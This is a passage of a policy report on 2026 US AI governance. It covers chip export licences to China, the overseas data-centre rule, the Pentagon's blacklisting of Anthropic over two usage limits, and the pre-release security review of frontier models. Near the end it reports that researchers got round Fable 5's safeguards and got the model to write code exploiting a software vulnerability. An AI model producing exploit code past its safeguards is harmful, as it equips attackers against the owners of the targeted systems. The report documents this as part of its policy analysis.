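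Those approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it says are linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for such companies, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The timing weakens this criticism somewhat. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD only in June 2026, after the period the records cover, according to the conservative site RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026). But Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, and it accounts for 17% of the approved chips.

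### Why so few chips arrived

The published records mark the approved orders "not shipped", according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. In mid-May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. A source told Reuters that Chinese buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026).

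ByteDance and Tencent received the first sizeable deliveries in the summer, roughly 10,000 H200s each. Beijing approves each purchase separately and makes companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to Chinese customers in the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

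Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the company had sold them all in that quarter, it would have earned $4,000 per chip, far below the usual price. Many of the chips may be unsold stock, or Reuters's figure may be wrong.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been "a paucity of orders" for H200s because China was trying to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But the applications for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more than they received, even if some sellers applied for more than they expected to sell. The small number of deliveries therefore reflects Beijing's policy more than Chinese labs' needs.

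### Whether sales hold China back

Supporters say the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Huang argues that a complete ban would speed up China's development of competing processors. When the January rule came out, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, other officials thought that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for technological independence without giving up the American lead.

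Raimondo had the same goal in 2024, to keep China from making its own advanced chips, but she pursued it by refusing to sell equipment. A government could combine the two policies by selling finished chips and withholding the machines that make them.

Supporters of chip sales can point out that Chinese companies worked harder on their own AI chips after the 2022 controls, and that Huawei's Ascend 910C is now good enough for many uses. It is hard to know how much of this the controls caused, because Beijing was already paying and ordering companies to develop a domestic industry. Beijing's response when sales resumed is stronger evidence. It told companies to pause H200 purchases in January 2026 and then limited them to "special circumstances". It had already barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Nvidia cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on its chips if Beijing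 limits how many they can buy.

Opponents say the sales give China the means to catch up. The H200 has about six times the performance of the H20, and Tom's Hardware describes a cluster of 10,000 H200s as comparable to the systems behind the GPT-4 generation of models. The leading American labs now use systems of more than 100,000 chips. A Chinese company with a full allowance of 75,000 H200s would be much closer to that scale than one with the 10,000 that Beijing let in.

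Chinese labs also seem to need Nvidia's chips most for training. After repeatedly failing to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training and used Huawei's to run its models. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for a frontier model and received 16,000. He put Huawei's capacity for the year at about 750,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If it is, by May Washington had approved more chips for China than Huawei could make in all of 2026.

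Beijing's import policy further weakens the case for selling. If Beijing admits foreign chips only where Chinese ones fall short, the sales help Chinese labs train frontier models but do little to discourage domestic chipmakers, who keep the rest of the market. Nvidia could reply that a few tens of thousands of chips make little difference to either the labs or the chipmakers, and so far this is probably right.

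The two arguments also concern different periods. Chips that arrive this year can train a model within months, whereas a dependent chip industry would be an advantage over a decade or more. An official who thinks the next few years will be decisive, or who wants to buy time for a slowdown, should therefore prefer to withhold chips. Selling them makes more sense if winning means having the world run on American technology, as David Sacks has described it.

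### Treasury against Commerce

US export controls covered shipments of AI chips to China and to companies with headquarters there, but until November 2026 Chinese developers could often legally rent the same chips in places such as Malaysia and use them remotely, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for AI chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and did not replace it for 18 months.

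Bessent spent months pushing for a rule on remote access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also favoured a tougher line. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, wanted a less restrictive one. Bessent made the dispute public by saying in a television interview that Commerce "has the pen", implying that Lutnick was causing the delay.

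Trump did not take a side at first. "One view is you don't want to insult China," he told reporters on 16 November, two days before he landed in China to meet Xi. He said the other view was to "do what you have to do", and that neither was wrong. BIS released the rule the same day. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed Commerce to act. After the trip, Bessent played down the disagreement and said everyone was following the president's instructions.

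It is unusual for a Treasury secretary to lead the push for controls, because economic departments usually defend trade. James Chen, a Taiwanese academic, told CNA that the dispute looked more like an internal power struggle than a confrontation with China (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). It could be both, since an official who wants more influence may also believe in the policy he uses to get it.

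### The rule on overseas data centres

The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to such a data centre needs a licence. Sites that pool their computing power count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a large system between buildings, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

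The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it counts for roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore around 760 H200s, less than a tenth of the 10,000-chip cluster that Tom's Hardware compares with GPT-4's. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips to run models for some customers or small experiments, but not to train a frontier model.

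The rule can also apply to chips already abroad. An owner who starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight warns that if a data centre's operator will not disclose its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence regardless of how the data centre uses the chips, with an exception for American companies.

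The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting AI model weights. BIS removed that control while tightening the limits on chips.

### What the Nvidia affair changed

A scandal at Nvidia had broken shortly before the rule appeared. On 29 October *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer already accused of passing restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Jensen Huang admitted on 8 November to an affair with her, resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November after Trump and Vance pressed Nvidia's board. The *Los Angeles Times* placed the resignation on the weekend of 14–15 November, but Eastland's report of an 11-day absence fits the earlier date.

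Jensen Huang confirmed some of this in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said that the relationship had lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, and that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and said he did not believe he had given Alice Huang sensitive information (The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*). China denies her alleged intelligence ties, and nobody has publicly proven them (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). Investigators are still examining Megaspeed.

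The clearest change in policy came on 23 November, when Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List. According to the *Times* account that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them; the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Mast published the licence records during the scandal, though they cover a period after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed.

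The affair probably affected the speed of other changes more than their content. Bessent had wanted the data-centre rule for months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to restrict chip sales (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). By July, members of Congress were trying to add three such bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

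But the scandal made it harder for Nvidia to resist. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable. On 30 November, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Nvidia's tracking software. Huang told senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

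### The defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The version the House passed for fiscal year 2027 had no comparable chip provisions. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding three bills to the final text, according to Eastland's sources.

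| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and limit remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require a way of tracking or monitoring advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by foreign companies such as ASML, after a period of negotiation with allies |

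By 4 December negotiators had not published the defence bill's final text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and Trump had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Equipment makers had already won one concession in the Match Act. An earlier version banned them from servicing restricted machines in China, but now they will need permission to do so.

The AI Overwatch Act is less strict than its supporters suggest. BIS could apparently go on licensing the H200, because it is a generation older than Blackwell, even though Senator Elizabeth Warren summed up the act's message as "Don't send chips to China". A November draft would have made the ban permanent, according to Lau and colleagues. If the 18-month version became law in January 2027, the ban could end in mid-2028. Trump already opposes selling Blackwell chips for now, but he told Fox News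 in November that he might allow it in two or three years. At its minimum length, the ban would expire before then. It would mainly stop him from allowing sales sooner, which the history of the H20 suggests he might do.

### Whether anyone has used the time

Chip controls gave the United States time, but neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has used it to slow American developers. Biden's officials justified the controls by pointing to what China's military might do. Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Since he sees the lead itself as protection, he has no reason to give up any of it by slowing those labs.

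A government that wanted to use its lead over China to pause frontier AI development would need to know how long the chip controls would last. In under two years, Washington banned the H20, allowed it, allowed a chip six times as powerful and then restricted rentals. A pause that relied on controls like these could lose its justification partway through. Controls set by law would be harder to reverse, but the AI Overwatch Act would guarantee them for only 18 months.

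The controls also make it harder to negotiate the alternative, a slowdown agreed with China. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that the Match Act was likely to be "a pretty big red line". In October 2025 China had responded to an extension of American export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments later shelved their measures. Still, Trump and Xi reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect, so chip controls don't necessarily prevent all cooperation.

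### A lobby without the race argument

Nvidia got much of what it wanted as long as it had Trump's support. Within a year it defeated the GAIN AI Act and won back permission to sell the H20 and then the H200. Lobbying may not fully explain this, because Trump had his own reasons to allow sales, including wanting good relations with Xi. Even with Trump's support, Nvidia never won permission to sell its best chips, and Beijing kept it from earning much from the ones it could sell.

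Officials who wanted tighter controls had a strong security argument throughout, but it was not enough. They also needed a Treasury secretary willing to criticise a colleague in public, and they may have needed the scandal. The committee has now authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

Nvidia's setbacks do not mean that Washington would overrule frontier developers as readily. Fear of China worked against Nvidia, and other AI companies had little reason to help it. Anthropic, for example, wants tighter chip controls, and the GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on Nvidia's chips. If the government tried to limit AI training in the United States, the developers and many security officials would both argue that the country must stay ahead of China.

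Even supporters of chip controls disagree about what the United States should use its lead in AI for. Scott opened the hearing by saying, "Sitting this race out is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, who spoke next and supports the same three bills, said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence".

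## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fought Anthropic over two limits the company insisted on for military use of its Claude models. Neither limit would have slowed the development of any model, but the government's response gives some idea of what a developer might face if it tried to slow down.

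### The contract and the two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. They could use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

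In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy.

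Dario Amodei defended the two limits on different grounds in his emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law does not address. A promise to obey the law therefore could not settle that concern. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. As Claude's maker, Anthropic is well placed to judge its reliability.

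### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

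The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. A defender of Hegseth could explain both as ways of applying pressure, but only by conceding that the designation was a bargaining tool rather than a finding about security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal papers on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before.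 On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

| Law | Purpose | Use against Anthropic | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 10, section 3252 (enacted after a 2010 Senate report) | Keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive military information systems | Designation on 3 March | Struck down in California |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA, 2018) | Let agencies exclude risky suppliers, including subcontractors | Separate designation on 3 March | Upheld in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
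| Defense Production Act (1950) | Let the president direct private industry to meet defence needs | Threat on 24 February | Not used |

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

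On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also found that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.

By then, much of the department's technical case had failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but the company cannot access or change a model once the military has deployed it. The department stopped relying on Michael's warning and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. Lin pointed out that the department tests each new model before using it and can buy from another company.

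The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may tamper with a system. The majority therefore did not need to find hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. Its evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms.

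That evidence looks weak beside Lin's account. She describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and says Anthropic promptly worked to fix them. She also found that an Anthropic executive had questioned one military use to a contractor, but that Amodei then confirmed the company had no objection. The D.C. Circuit's majority, however, asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also required malice. She had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

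On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

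As December approached, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own contracts and order contractors to remove it from their military work. Lin's injunction still protected Anthropic's business with other agencies and its dealings with contractors on unrelated work.

### Who decides what the military may do

The department mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide which lawful operations the military carries out, because voters can remove a president but not a supplier. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in April that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Michael also objected on practical grounds, saying Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

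Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In his view, when a company declines to sell its product for a purpose it considers unsafe, the government is still free to buy a different product.

The limits amounted to a veto only if the department could not turn to other suppliers. Hegseth himself said it had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns, so Anthropic could not have stopped it from doing anything. The department would have a stronger case if every frontier developer set the same limits, because companies would then be deciding what the military could do.

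The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). So it seems the department would lose little by accepting the limits. The department could answer that somebody has to interpret words like "mass surveillance" and "autonomous", and that it does not want to argue about them with a supplier in a crisis.

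This is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not justify ordering a defence contractor to stop using Claude in its civilian business. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that order. Michael made a narrower case on CNBC on 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said weapons developers are part of the department's supply chain, so terms that stop them using Claude for weapons development put that supply chain at risk. Those limits are broader than the two in the court record, and he may have meant Anthropic's commercial terms.

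### What rival developers did

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. In an internal memo that leaked the following week, Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" the safeguards that OpenAI said it had agreed with the department. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the department's business.

Many employees of Anthropic's rivals took its side, and some from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. Four trade groups also filed in support, including CCIA, which had fought state AI laws. The docket entries that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists up to August include no brief from a rival developer in its own name. They include one from a group with ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress among its members, whose estimates of the American lead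 over China are among the most detailed.

OpenAI's deal made it easier for the department to do without Claude. A company that sets a limit alone may lose business to a competitor without preventing the use it objects to. For a limit to have much effect on the military, companies would all have to keep to it, or Congress would have to write it into law.

### Whether safety limits bring penalties

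In Lin's view, the government punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, so a company that negotiated quietly might have escaped punishment. The D.C. Circuit's majority found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term and not from its advocacy. The majority's finding is worse for safety-minded developers because the department may then lawfully exclude a supplier just for setting limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could now use FASCSA against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

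The majority also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though Anthropic cannot alter the model after deployment. Training models to refuse dangerous requests is one of developers' main safeguards against misuse. If a tendency to refuse counts as a supply chain risk, a developer that sells to the military has a reason to weaken that training, at least in the military versions of its models.

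Anthropic's opponents have also used its safety warnings against it. A Trump-aligned think tank urged the full court not to rehear the case and cited the company's own statements about the threats from frontier AI, according to *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026).

The dispute's cost to Anthropic is uncertain. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts. Yet Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing on 19 November. Investors evidently thought it could survive the loss of military business. But Lin had blocked the broadest measures for nearly eight months by then, so the listing does not show that a company could survive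 a boycott by every defence contractor.

### Whether the military would oppose a slowdown

The military had come to rely on Claude. It reportedly used the model in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. In April, a month after the designation, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The government wanted Anthropic's best model even as it told a court that it could not trust the company. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker.

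Still, Hegseth was willing to give up a model he admired rather than accept limits on it. He could do so because other developers offered him similar models. If a slowdown bound every American developer, the department could not avoid it by switching developers, so it would have more reason to fight the slowdown than it had to fight Anthropic.

The Pentagon might not object to every restraint. As a customer, it wants access to the best models and control over how it uses them. A rule that delayed public release while security agencies examined a model could suit the Pentagon, because it might get the model before anyone else. A cap on computing power or a halt to training would delay the next model for the military as well as the public, and officials would probably ask whether China was doing the same.

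China hardly came up in this dispute. When Trump and Hegseth announced the measures, they spoke of American troops and who commands them, and neither mentioned China. A military can therefore have its own reasons to resist safety limits even when nobody claims that a rival is about to pull ahead.

The Defense Production Act might also matter if a company paused on its own. Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain an existing model on the government's terms, and a later administration could similarly threaten a developer that withheld a new model. Forcing a company to train a model it had decided not to build would go much further. Because Hegseth never carried out his threat, no court has decided whether the act lets the government obtain even an existing model on its own terms.

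### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic changed its rules on development during the dispute. Its Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards the company must have in place to what its models can do. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. The new policy relies more on publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

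The new condition applies the race argument to companies instead of countries. The title of Semafor's report on the change, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), gives the same motive.

Competition explains Anthropic's decision to drop the pause pledge better than pressure from the Pentagon does. The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, but a company could hardly have rewritten such a policy in response to a threat it received that day. The department had been pressing Anthropic since the autumn, so earlier pressure could have played some part, but the evidence for this is weak. In Lin's detailed account of the negotiations, the two sides argue about how the military may use Claude, and the pause pledge never comes up. Dropping the pledge gave the department nothing it had asked for, and two days later Amodei publicly refused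 its demands.

Anthropic thus kept two limits that put its military business at risk but dropped one that could have made it lose its place at the frontier. A government cannot count on a developer to pause alone if even one willing to defy the Pentagon will pause only when it is well ahead. Anthropic later called for a slowdown that would also bind its competitors.

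## Security review of frontier models before release

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after its launch, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict another model to customers the government had approved. These actions came while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude, and less than a year and a half after Trump had abolished a milder set of rules.

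### The rules Trump abolished

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth later threatened to invoke against Anthropic. The order required companies to report to the government on their largest training runs, those using more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe each run, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The order gave officials no power to delay a release, so a company could launch a model even after reporting alarming test results.

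In October 2024 Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI. It made the AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, the main contact for developers willing to have their models tested before release. Biden also told the NSA to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and the Department of Energy to develop them for nuclear and radiological risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had by then agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release.

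Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he described this kind of change as "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers. His officials also contrasted Biden's "top-down" approach with their own habit of working with industry, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. But the reporting rule can hardly have slowed companies down, because those it covered tested their models anyway. Trump's officials probably objected more to the compulsion than to any delay, since the voluntary testing agreements survived.

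### How Mythos changed the debate

Anthropic itself was the first to restrain Claude Mythos Preview, giving access only to a limited group of companies and institutions in April 2026. It warned that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities to distribute more widely, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access through this programme, called Project Glasswing.

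Officials took the warning seriously. David Sacks, who tends to oppose regulation, complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", according to The Journal. Sacks thought Amodei had alarmed people, but conceded there was "some truth" to the claim about the model's capabilities. Anthropic says it began working with the government on a new policy around 21 April. It dealt with the Treasury, the Commerce Department, two White House offices and the security agencies.

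A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities gives officials a more practical reason to delay its release than most other AI risks do. It can help attackers break into a system or help the system's owner fix the flaws first. If banks, utilities and government departments get the model a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix their software in that time. Delaying release for research on keeping AI under control has a less certain benefit, because nobody knows how much research would be enough.

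Fear of losing the US lead in AI still nearly stopped the policy, and it weakened the final order. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he privately signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, which kept the review.

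### What the order requires and what the framework adds

Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to design the review with advice from the White House and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days. The government and the developer also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early.

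The 30 days in the order come before a model's release to the trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a delay before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait well over a month even if the government never exceeds its 30 days.

Trump's order leaves the workings of the review to a separate framework, due by 1 August. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director circulated a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. The White House finished the framework on time but decided not to publish it. Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August and spoke to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

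| Question | Published order | Reported framework | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; open models are exempt | Where the threshold lies |
| Who reviews them? | NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several offices | Who settles disagreements |
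| When? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As close to public release as possible | How long partners have the model to themselves |
| How do reviewers protect the model? | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk | High-security storage, access logs and limits on employees' access | Whether the limits bind the developer's own staff |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes, participation is voluntary | Still described as voluntary | What officials do if one refuses |

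The published threshold covers only cyber capabilities. Testing whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons still depends on CAISI's agreements with developers, unless the framework's broader phrase "national security risks" includes such help.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office and three other bodies. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wants to know the legal basis for the review and says the administration set it up without one.

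The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September, but on 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index of withheld records, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. The framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, was still secret in early November.

The index does list 28 records, nearly all emails to AI companies, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a model early. The government says it drew up these lists of partners from confidential customer lists it had received. So officials were deciding which of a company's customers could have a new model early. The first of these records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework existed.

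The government's reasons for secrecy have also changed. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official defended the decision not to publish in August by saying, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". In October the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. Either officials classified it after August, or the official's remark did not apply to the framework itself.

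### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called the order the first known use of export control powers of this kind. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, describes it as an "is informed" notice, by which BIS tells a particular company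 that it needs a licence.

The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

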